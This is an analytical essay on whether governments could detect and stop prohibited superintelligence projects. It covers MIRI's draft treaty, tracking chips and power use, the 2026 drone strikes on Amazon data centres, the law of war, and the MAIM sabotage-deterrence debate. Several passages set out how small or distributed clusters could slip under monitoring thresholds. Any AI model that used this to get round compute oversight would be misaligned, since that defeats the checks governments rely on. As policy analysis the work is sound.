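The wartime examples leave out alliances that failed to form. Britain, France and the Soviet Union negotiated in the summer of 1939 but did not reach an agreement. Stalin made a pact with Hitler instead, and joined the war against Germany only after it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. An ASI might give no comparable warning before it was too late to act. Germany was also an outside enemy, whereas a member of an AI coalition might be tempted to build ASI itself. MIRI concedes that people could doubt whether the threat is clear, external or possible to defeat, but expects the threat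 to become clearer with time.

Even people who work on AI safety currently disagree about the danger. In *Book Review* (2025), Alexander puts their typical estimates of the chance of a catastrophe at 5, 15 or 30%, and guesses that MIRI's is around 95 to 99%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most put the chance below 10%.

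These differences could decide whether a coalition acts. In the first section's example of a very large harm (V = 1,000), an enforcer acts if it is more than about 14% confident. A government at 5% would hold back, one at 15% would only just favour acting, and one that shared MIRI's view would clearly favour it. Confidence that a particular data centre was about to cause a disaster would usually be lower than any of these figures. If the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons, C would be much higher than in the example.

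The Spectator similarly objects that the book's plan depends on the great powers trusting one another. It doubts that China would accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research. Even if China shared the fear of ASI, it might well suspect that the United States had other reasons to attack.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and the version published in July 2026 still says that the political will does not exist (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). MIRI responds in its summary that political will often appears suddenly, for instance after a crisis or a near miss. It suggests starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information and giving notice of large training runs.

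### The risk of abuse

A standing permission to use force could help a state that wanted to attack for other reasons. It could present the target's data centre as a danger to humanity, claim there was no time to wait, and bomb it. The other members would have promised not to retaliate against an attack that met the article's terms, which would reduce the risk for dishonest attackers as well as honest ones. The evidence might be no better than the single soil sample behind the American attack on the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan.

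Yudkowsky's defence of lawful force depends on states using it predictably. One reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* replied that states often use violence capriciously, by making exceptions to their own rules. The ban on regime change in Article XII and the required public statement are meant to prevent this. They would make abuse easier to recognise, but someone would still have to punish it.

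That job would fall to the Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China and could act only if both agreed. The draft doesn't require a member to stand aside when the council reviews that member's attack, so either country could block a finding against itself, much as it can at the Security Council. The treaty on the book's website has a 15-member council that makes most decisions by majority vote. Under that version, the United States or China could lose a vote on its own conduct, which would make the review more serious but might also keep them from joining.

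## Can governments find and stop prohibited AI development?

Article XII of the draft agreement would let a state bomb a data centre where someone was working towards ASI, but the site would have to be found first. The difficulty of finding it depends on how far the work has got. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so it leaves traces much as an enrichment plant does. Training produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of that file can make more, as with a culture of bacteria, so a trained model is harder to find and seize than uranium.

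| | Enriched uranium | Pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How visible the work is | large plants are visible, though Iran and Iraq hid some for years | laboratories look much alike from outside | large training runs are visible; small clusters and research mostly aren't |
| How concentrated the inputs are | few legal suppliers, plus smugglers such as Khan | ordinary equipment, sold widely | a handful of chip makers; algorithms and copied models need no supplier |
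| How quickly the owner can rebuild | months to years | days, from one vial | months to years for a data centre; almost at once for a model with a backup |
| How much ordinary use it has | power stations, some medicine | medicine, vaccines, farming | more than a billion users |

Ordinary use makes a shutdown expensive and inspection harder. The draft agreement would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to tell whether a data centre was running an old model or training a new one on the same chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that this would be difficult from power use alone if a state tried to deceive the inspectors. Most of the technical methods it reviews needed years of development, although inspectors inside the building could often make up for that. *Detection of dark compute via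 grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) cites newer work that distinguished training from ordinary running by the rhythm of a site's power use.

### What a large training run gives away

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through a few companies. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centres need many other specialised parts, whose suppliers also keep records. UN inspectors caught Iraq similarly, by comparing its purchases of growth media with what its hospitals could have used.

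However, millions of chips are already in use, and some have no known owner. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Drawing on these counts in *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think that further work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

They also estimate what outsiders could see at sites of different sizes, measured in H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power. The last column below is a separate calculation of how long each site would take to reach the draft agreement's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations if its chips ran at 40% of their rated speed.

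| Size in H100s | Approximate power | What outsiders could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | difficult to hide even with great effort | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | unusually large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually pick out | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months |
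| 16 | 0.03 MW, with cooling | nothing distinctive | 5 years |

The satellite figure comes from a single open study, whose software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But a state that tried to hide a larger site might succeed, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Such a site could exceed the limit within days, so if an enforcer found it a month late, the model would already be trained.

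Electricity records might reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling would draw about 26 kW around the clock, as much as 20 American households, whereas most businesses use far less power at night. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had consumption nearly as steady as a cluster's. If that share held for all of the roughly 492,000 American buildings of that size, inspectors would have to visit about 3,700 buildings that had no cluster.

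An operator could instead hide the cluster behind the electricity meter of a large factory. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios, finding at least one site in a network hidden this way would take about as many visits as American workplace-safety inspectors already make, around 30,000 a year.

This kind of search has a precedent in British Columbia, where the electricity company BC Hydro compared readings from different points on its network to find cannabis growers who were stealing power. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 growing sites with stolen power at the peak, each using roughly as much as a 16-chip cluster. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

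But BC Hydro was searching its own network, and Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power. A government can demand the same electricity records from companies on its territory, but a foreign government would need that government's permission to see them. A foreign government can use satellites without permission, but they are least useful for the small sites that electricity records could reveal. To find those, it would depend mostly on spies, defectors and sales records.

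### Testing the limits in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for any training run between 10²² operations and the 10²⁴ limit. They would limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility.

These numbers leave a gap, because the owner of a small unregistered cluster could break the agreement by training without approval, and no inspector would be present to notice. A cluster of 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about 18 days to reach 10²², the point at which a run requires prior approval. In six months it could reach the limit on further training of an existing model.

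Several small clusters can also train a model together. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models training methods in which each cluster works on its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others, so an ordinary internet connection is enough. Two clusters of 16 H100s, costing $1.6 million, could pass 10²⁴ operations within two years. Reaching 10²⁵ would take 34 clusters and about $31 million, and reaching 10²⁶ would take about 4,700 clusters and $3.8 billion. Because dividing the work that finely is inefficient, the largest of these runs would produce a model only as good as one trained at a single site with about a fifth of the computation.

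Rahman, who works at MIRI, the group that drafted the agreement, proposes closing part of the gap by limiting memory as well as speed. Parshall reports that the draft now limits an unregistered cluster to 1,280 GB of memory. Sixteen standard H100s have exactly that much, so the new limit would not affect Rahman's two-cluster example. But it would make larger runs more expensive, because the cheapest way to reach 10²⁵ in Rahman's model uses chips with more memory.

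Any fixed limit on training computation weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from three to sixty. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in about four years at the slow rate, and in little more than one at the fast rate. Using a model is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year.

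The draft agreement therefore restricts research as well as hardware. An algorithm can fit in a short paper or in someone's memory, so satellites and electricity meters can't detect it. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and note that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable models. A government might expose a secret project by recruiting many of them. This check weakens as AI systems do more of the research.

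### Models that are already out

Controls on training don't affect models that people can already download. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. If a company trained a dangerous model and then deleted it, other governments would have no good way to check whether any copies survived. Similarly, Iraq destroyed its weapons in secret and could not prove it afterwards.

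Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November 2026. The company had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous version had scored 33%. If a government later decided that the model was too dangerous, it could punish people for using it but could not recall the copies they had downloaded.

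The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller argues that AI is "just distributed computing", so nobody could govern it as a whole without controlling computers and networks everywhere, which he considers unrealistic at best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

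Mueller's argument is convincing for small clusters and published models. It is weaker for the most capable new models, because Rahman's figures show that the cost of a dispersed training run rises quickly. For now, a government could probably detect most attempts to train such a model on its own territory, but it would have a much harder time stopping people from catching up with existing models.

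### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

If a government can find a data centre, it can also bomb it. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting such commercial data centres.

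The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires did further damage. People in the Emirates lost access to banking, payment and food-delivery services. On 15 September, more than six months later, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its three groups of data centres in the Emirates. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain sites were effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon said it was replacing the equipment but gave no date for reopening.

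Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether any armed forces were using these buildings. It suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten off investors in the Gulf and make people there feel the effects of the war.

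The attack shows that fairly cheap drones can put a large data centre out of use for months, but it is poor evidence that bombing would stop AI development. Iran was not trying to stop any research, and there is no public evidence that anyone was training a leading model at these sites. Amazon's customers moved their work to other countries, and the company still planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure. A developer with only one suitable site would have suffered more. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates considered putting data centres underground, much as Iraq and Iran responded when they feared air strikes.

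### When a data centre is a lawful target

Once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict governs which buildings an army may attack. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough, because the armed forces must be using that particular building or planning to. If the attacker is in doubt, it must treat the building as civilian.

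Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. An attacker has to establish that role before it attacks. There is no public evidence that any armed forces were using the three sites. If none were using them or planning to, the strikes were unlawful.

Lawyers disagree about whether someone attacking a data centre that serves both soldiers and civilians must weigh the damage to civilian servers inside it. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military target, so the attacker need not weigh that damage, while the International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must. On either view, an attacker has to consider foreseeable physical harm to civilians, such as deaths after a hospital loses its systems, but not mere inconvenience.

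Moffet and Travers take a stricter position in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. They argue that a bomb cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building, so attacks on data centres are "generally prohibited", and they call Iran's strikes likely war crimes. They also report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, but say there is too little information to judge those attacks.

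An attack on a data centre for breaking the draft agreement would be hard to justify under any of these views. A company that trained a commercial model above the limit would break the agreement, but the training would contribute nothing to military action unless armed forces were using the model or planned to. The attacker would have to argue that ASI is a weapon no matter who builds it. That might persuade a government that already fears extinction, but it would stretch the usual meaning of a military target.

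### How long sabotage might delay a project

Modelling suggests that attacks on American and Chinese AI computing power would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by roughly one to five years. Attacks in the last year before ASI was due delayed it by at most three years in every scenario.

The delay is short partly because companies are adding chips so fast. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and expects deliveries of another 200 over the next year. If an attack destroys 90 of the 100 but the deliveries continue, the country will have 210 units after a year instead of 300. Without the attack, its computing power would have tripled over the year at a steady growth rate, reaching 210 units about four months earlier.

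If a country's AI hardware is attacked, its government could take over the surviving chips and give them to the leading project, which in some scenarios cancels most of the delay from the attack. The researchers would also still know everything they had learned.

These estimates assume that the country is determined to continue and pays to rebuild. Private investors might refuse to put billions of dollars into recently bombed sites, which would lengthen the delay. The estimates also depend on very uncertain forecasts of how quickly AI will speed up its own development. Still, the result resembles the record of attacks on nuclear programs, in which bombing usually caused some delay but did not determine whether the country would try again. Even if an attack succeeded, the harm from a nuclear-armed state's retaliation could far outweigh the benefit.

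### What governments can do at home

A government has much more power over companies on its own territory. It can question a company's staff and order it to open its records, and the company has no army. The chances of detection and of ending the project are therefore both close to 1 in the owner's choice from the first section. With the same values for the project and the added loss (B = 100, L = 150), and full trust in the promise of restraint, the owner stops if it thinks the government is more than 40% likely to act. The owner's decision then depends almost entirely on whether it expects the government to use its power.

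On 12 June 2026 the American government used export controls to order Anthropic, a leading AI company, to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it would have to disable both models for all customers to comply, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) linked the order to concerns about cybersecurity.

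Anthropic yielded faster than any foreign programme in the nuclear record. The government did not need a new law or a raid, and Anthropic evidently believed that it would enforce the order. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, so the order did not stop Anthropic from training new models. It took two finished models off the market for less than three weeks, and in November the company released successors to both.

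The government uses the same laws against people who smuggle chips. In October 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, some of them to China. He faced up to ten years in prison. At the draft agreement's price for H100s, that sum would buy about 5,000 chips, enough to pass the 10²⁴ limit in six days. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so nobody can say what share the authorities catch.

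Existing laws mostly require AI developers to disclose information and test their models. California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and can fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that spends billions of dollars on data centres could easily pay the Californian fine. Neither law sets a size above which training is forbidden.

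The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Congress has not passed the bill. The research on ordinary crime suggests that, if it became law, the severity of the penalties would matter less than whether companies expected to be caught and charged.

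The White House chose a voluntary approach that same month. On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed an accord, and in December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that minimum standards for internal controls would follow by 31 January 2027. Auditors could help the government see much more of what these companies are doing. But a company that breaks its promise mainly risks its reputation and the government's goodwill, unless officials can use a law against it.

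### Would a government act against its own companies?

Sceptics argue that a government that wants to lead the world in AI will not stop the companies that give it the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Losing the lead adds to C in the enforcer's condition from the first section, q·s·V > C, even though the target cannot fight back.

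Companies can also make enforcement politically harder. Barnett lists their influence, the public's growing dependence on AI and weak enforcement among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He thinks company influence and weak enforcement are reversible, but dependence would be difficult to undo. If a government waits for clearer evidence of danger, a shutdown may therefore hurt more voters and businesses.

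Sceptics have a good example in American chip policy. On 8 December 2025 prosecutors publicised the case against Hsu, whose shipments included Nvidia's H200 chips. The same day Trump announced he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Licensed sales are legally different from smuggling, but a smuggler or a foreign government could reasonably wonder how dangerous the United States thought these chips were.

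The order against Anthropic is the best evidence that a government can want AI leadership and still act against a leading company. The US government disabled an American company's most advanced products because it saw a threat to national security, despite some harm to American customers. *Lawfare*, a national security law publication, argued in October 2026 that the government now has a licensing system for advanced models in practice, although a June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

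The two cases are compatible if the government wants to control powerful AI without slowing its development. It would act when a finished model looked dangerous or might reach an enemy, and hold back when enforcement would make the country lose its lead. An American developer would have good reason to believe a threat to restrict a release, but much less to believe a threat to end its research. Foreign governments would also want their own inspectors to confirm that the United States was enforcing a ban at home. A government would give much stronger evidence of its resolve by ordering a developer to abandon a large training run that competitors abroad were free to repeat, but none is known to have done so.

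## Would a nuclear power believe threats against its AI projects?

A government that will not stop its own AI companies might still try to stop a rival's. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that the great powers can already stop one another's AI projects. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds.

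The United States and China are the states most likely to make and receive such threats, and both have nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when Israel or the United States bombed their nuclear sites.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals would fear a state that alone had ASI. It might invent weapons faster than others could counter them, perhaps including a working defence against nuclear missiles. If it lost control of the ASI, every other country would be in danger too. In a passage quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they conclude that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities".

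A worried state would begin with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. This escalation ladder gives the project's owner several chances to back down.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the original paper's prediction that states will behave this way whether or not anyone plans it from its recommendation that governments help make the arrangement stable, for example by discussing their limits and letting rivals check what they are building.

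The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power threatens to retaliate if it is attacked. A state can maintain that threat for decades without carrying it out, even while its rival improves its own weapons. Under MAIM, the rival's progress triggers the attack, so the enforcer has to judge how far the rival's research has got and then strike first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call such attacks preemptive, although most would be preventive, like those in MIRI's draft agreement.

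The comparison with Iran is useful, but it leaves out the largest risk, which is that China could destroy American cities. By contrast, Iran could hit American bases, close a shipping route and damage data centres in the Gulf.

### Would nuclear weapons still protect a state?

A state has much less reason to risk war over a rival's ASI if its own nuclear weapons would still protect it. James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons limit what a state could do with advanced AI, which weakens the motive to strike. Even with ASI, a government that wanted to conquer China would have to expect to lose some of its own cities.

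The AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner disagrees. He expects ASI to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. In a commentary, the legal research group LawAI says he could be right but is unsure, because nuclear arsenals might be hard to disable. Delaney points out that a country can keep its launch controls disconnected from outside networks, and that drones sent to jam its missile launchers would probably miss some. China has at least 600 warheads, so an attack that disabled 95% of them would still leave about 30.

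*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. AGI might find the best possible gamble for a state, but that gamble could still fail. Cyberattack is the most likely exception, since an AI might be far better than people at finding weaknesses in software. But no cyberattack has yet disabled an entire society.

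A rival might also never fall far behind. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could probably steal an American model. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that a short lag can mean a large gap in ability once AI speeds up research. If progress became ten times faster, a rival six months behind would lack what used to be five years of progress.

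Leaders may not see it that way, and they will act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller stresses in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If China's leaders share that doubt, they have little motive to threaten an American project, and American leaders who know this have little reason to expect a threat. A government could also start a war over an ASI project because it wrongly believed the project would succeed.

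### Where is the red line?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, which MIRI considers MAIM's biggest problem. The owner must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the enforcer must be able to monitor it and explain it clearly. The enforcer must also appear able and willing to act. The penalty must outweigh the gain, and the owner must care enough about gains and losses to be influenced.

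Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. A state doing this might improve its AI so quickly that nobody could catch up. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which an enforcer could react, because the recursion might be over before anyone had identified it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, the recursion would take months or years to produce ASI.

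Months may not be long enough to decide on an attack. Israel took about half a year to bomb Syria's reactor after reportedly obtaining photographs of the inside, and Syria was a much weaker country. A government considering an attack on a nuclear power would probably want better evidence and more time.

The line between acceptable and forbidden AI research is also blurred. Companies already use AI to help with AI research, and they can hand over a little more of the work each month without ever taking a step that seems to justify an attack. MIRI calls this "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney. It is difficult to forbid only the dangerous skill, AI research, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at that too. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it new tools or further training, and even they cannot fully predict the result. A foreign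 government would have to judge all this from stolen documents and intercepted messages.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. If nothing else works, an early act of sabotage can show the project's owner that it has gone too far.

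The power grid is weaker evidence than it looks, because rivals may have had no good reason to attack it in peacetime. A blackout is also a single event that everyone would notice, whereas the owner of an AI project may not learn which research will provoke an attack until the attack comes. Delaney gives a better example of useful ambiguity. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure nothing would happen.

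Inspections would make the line easier to monitor, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular because the enforcer needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. The enforcer could instead try to get them by threatening other things the owner values, though the owner would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

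MIRI would instead draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres, as its draft agreement does, because outsiders can see these activities more easily. But states would then have to give up a lot of AI development that might have been harmless.

### Would the penalty be large enough?

MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet destroyed only about a ninth of the centrifuges at Natanz. AI chips can be spread over many sites run by different companies. Staff who notice an attack can also switch off the power. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides continued at a slower pace.

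Even a threat to destroy an AI project completely might not deter the state that owns it. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. In the first section's model, this is the case where the added loss L is zero, so the owner may as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

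Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping the project. An owner that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. It may also choose safer methods if rivals tie their threats to the riskiest ones, such as a recursion. If it ignores every warning and keeps hardening its sites, its rivals learn that it is determined and can justify stronger action.

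This is a reasonable case that sabotage can slow a rival, but a slowdown is much less than the "assured" malfunction in the name. A state that thinks it can win the race despite some damage may accept the sabotage and keep competing. To make stopping the better choice for that state, the enforcer would have to threaten losses outside the AI project. MIRI notes that this replaces deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment, which carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

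### Would anyone dare to carry it out?

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest weakness of MAIM's threats is that the AI project's owner can deter the sabotage. America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack, so China might risk nuclear war even by attacking an American data centre with software. A missile would be riskier, because China's longest-range missiles are built to carry nuclear warheads, and Americans who saw one coming could not be sure it carried a conventional one.

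Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American warnings as evidence that vague threats work. If they are right, those warnings should also discourage China from sabotaging American AI.

The threat's credibility depends heavily on how bad the enforcer thinks ASI in a rival's hands would be compared with nuclear war. The table illustrates this using the enforcer's condition from the first section, q·s·V > C. It gives the confidence the enforcer needs before it acts, assuming that a strike has a 70% chance of success and costs 100 units in any case, and that a nuclear war would cost 20,000. All the numbers are invented.

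| Chance that the strike leads to nuclear war | If the rival's ASI would do 1,000 units of harm | If it would do 5,000 | If it would do 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 3% | 1% |
| 1% | 43% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | never acts | 31% | 8% |

Wildeford and Delaney suspect that China's leaders would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, a view that belongs towards the left of the table. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to see a rival's ASI as an imminent threat to their existence, which belongs on the right. An enforcer in the bottom right-hand corner would make a very believable threat, because it would act at 8% confidence despite a 5% chance of nuclear war. But at that level of confidence, more than nine in ten of its strikes would hit projects that did not pose the danger it feared.

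Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could cause mistaken attacks, but they blame the race to ASI rather than MAIM. They argue that states would be tempted to attack even without MAIM, and that agreed limits and inspections would make mistaken attacks less likely. The point about inspections is fair, but a government that publicly promises to sabotage a recursion may find it harder to back down when its evidence is uncertain.

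They also reject RAND's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive". They argue that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They think norms will change once governments understand what ASI could do. That may happen, but most governments currently see a large training run as ordinary business. Claiming self-defence against a training run would stretch the idea of an imminent attack even further than the claims about Iran did.

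### The record against nuclear powers

No state is known to have openly bombed, in peacetime, the nuclear programme of a country that already had a deliverable bomb. The United States held back from attacking China even before China's first nuclear test. Several later cases are near-exceptions.

| Case | What the attacker did | How it differs from a strike to stop research |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq against Israel, February 1991 | fired missiles towards the Dimona nuclear site, which fell in the desert | Iraq was already at war with an American-led coalition and had been firing at Israeli cities for weeks |
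| United States against North Korea, around 2010 | reportedly tried to plant a version of Stuxnet, but could not reach the right computers | covert; North Korea had tested two devices but may not have been able to deliver one |
| India against Pakistan, May 2025 | hit air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons | part of a four-day conflict that began with an attack on tourists; India denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site |
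| Ukraine against Russia, June 2025 | used smuggled drones to destroy bombers that can carry nuclear weapons | Russia had invaded Ukraine and was using such bombers to launch conventional missiles at it |

None of the victims responded with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons don't protect a country from every attack on something it values, especially when the attack is secret or a war has already begun. But none of these attackers tried to take away a capability that the victim thought its future power depended on. A nuclear power that planned to build ASI would therefore have good reason to expect spying and cyberattacks, but much less reason to expect missiles unless it was already at war with the enforcer. Delaney similarly thinks strikes on American AI sites would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

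### How an owner could avert an attack

The debate about MAIM has produced proposals for each of Mueller's three ways to avert an attack: denial, punishment and reassurance.

Denial would mean protecting data centres, spreading training over many sites and hiding how far the work has got. Wildeford and Delaney describe one option for the United States that combines denial with punishment, by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage. They admit this is risky but say it keeps open the chance of a decisive American victory. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening takes time and money away from the race. It could also look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and so prompt the attack it was meant to prevent.

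To reassure its rivals, a government would have to leave its AI projects partly exposed on purpose. Delaney suggests that a government that prefers MAIM to an American race could build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. It could also forgo the strongest computer security, so that rivals could see what it was doing and would not need to resort to missiles. But thieves could use the same weaknesses to steal a dangerous model, and companies would be unlikely to welcome a rule that left their secrets less secure.

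A promise not to use ASI against a rival would be harder to make believable. Before the United States had ASI, China could still punish it for breaking such a promise, but afterwards China might not be able to. Fearon described this commitment problem for rising states in general. As a possible solution, Delaney considers the United States training its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a successor without that rule. He doubts that Americans would want to constrain themselves so tightly. Chinese experts would also need some way to check that the AI had been trained to follow the rule.

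A state that threatens a rival's AI projects must also give assurances about its own. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would have strong reason to continue and retaliate. Delaney therefore expects that China would have to accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. Hendrycks and Khoja think mutual vulnerability could lead to such a bargain, since neither side is likely to accept a halt that it cannot verify and enforce. MIRI also recommends combining threats with inducements, such as a share in the benefits of AI.

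### One estimate of the odds

Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises, taking the United States as the leader and China as the enforcer.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI | about 70% |
| If so, China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

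Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. Each would have to be nearly 80% for the product to exceed 50%. Delaney doubts the last premise partly because China has a history of issuing "final warnings" that came to little, so Americans might take a new one as another bluff. He also thinks American leaders may see giving way as weakness even if a deal would be better for them.

The estimates are personal judgements, and the premises affect one another. As Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. The result is also an awkward measure of credibility, because the premise in the middle row requires an attack that causes a delay. If American leaders fully believed China's threat, they might slow down before China attacked anything. The 25% is better read as the chance of a dangerous confrontation that ends with the United States giving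 way.

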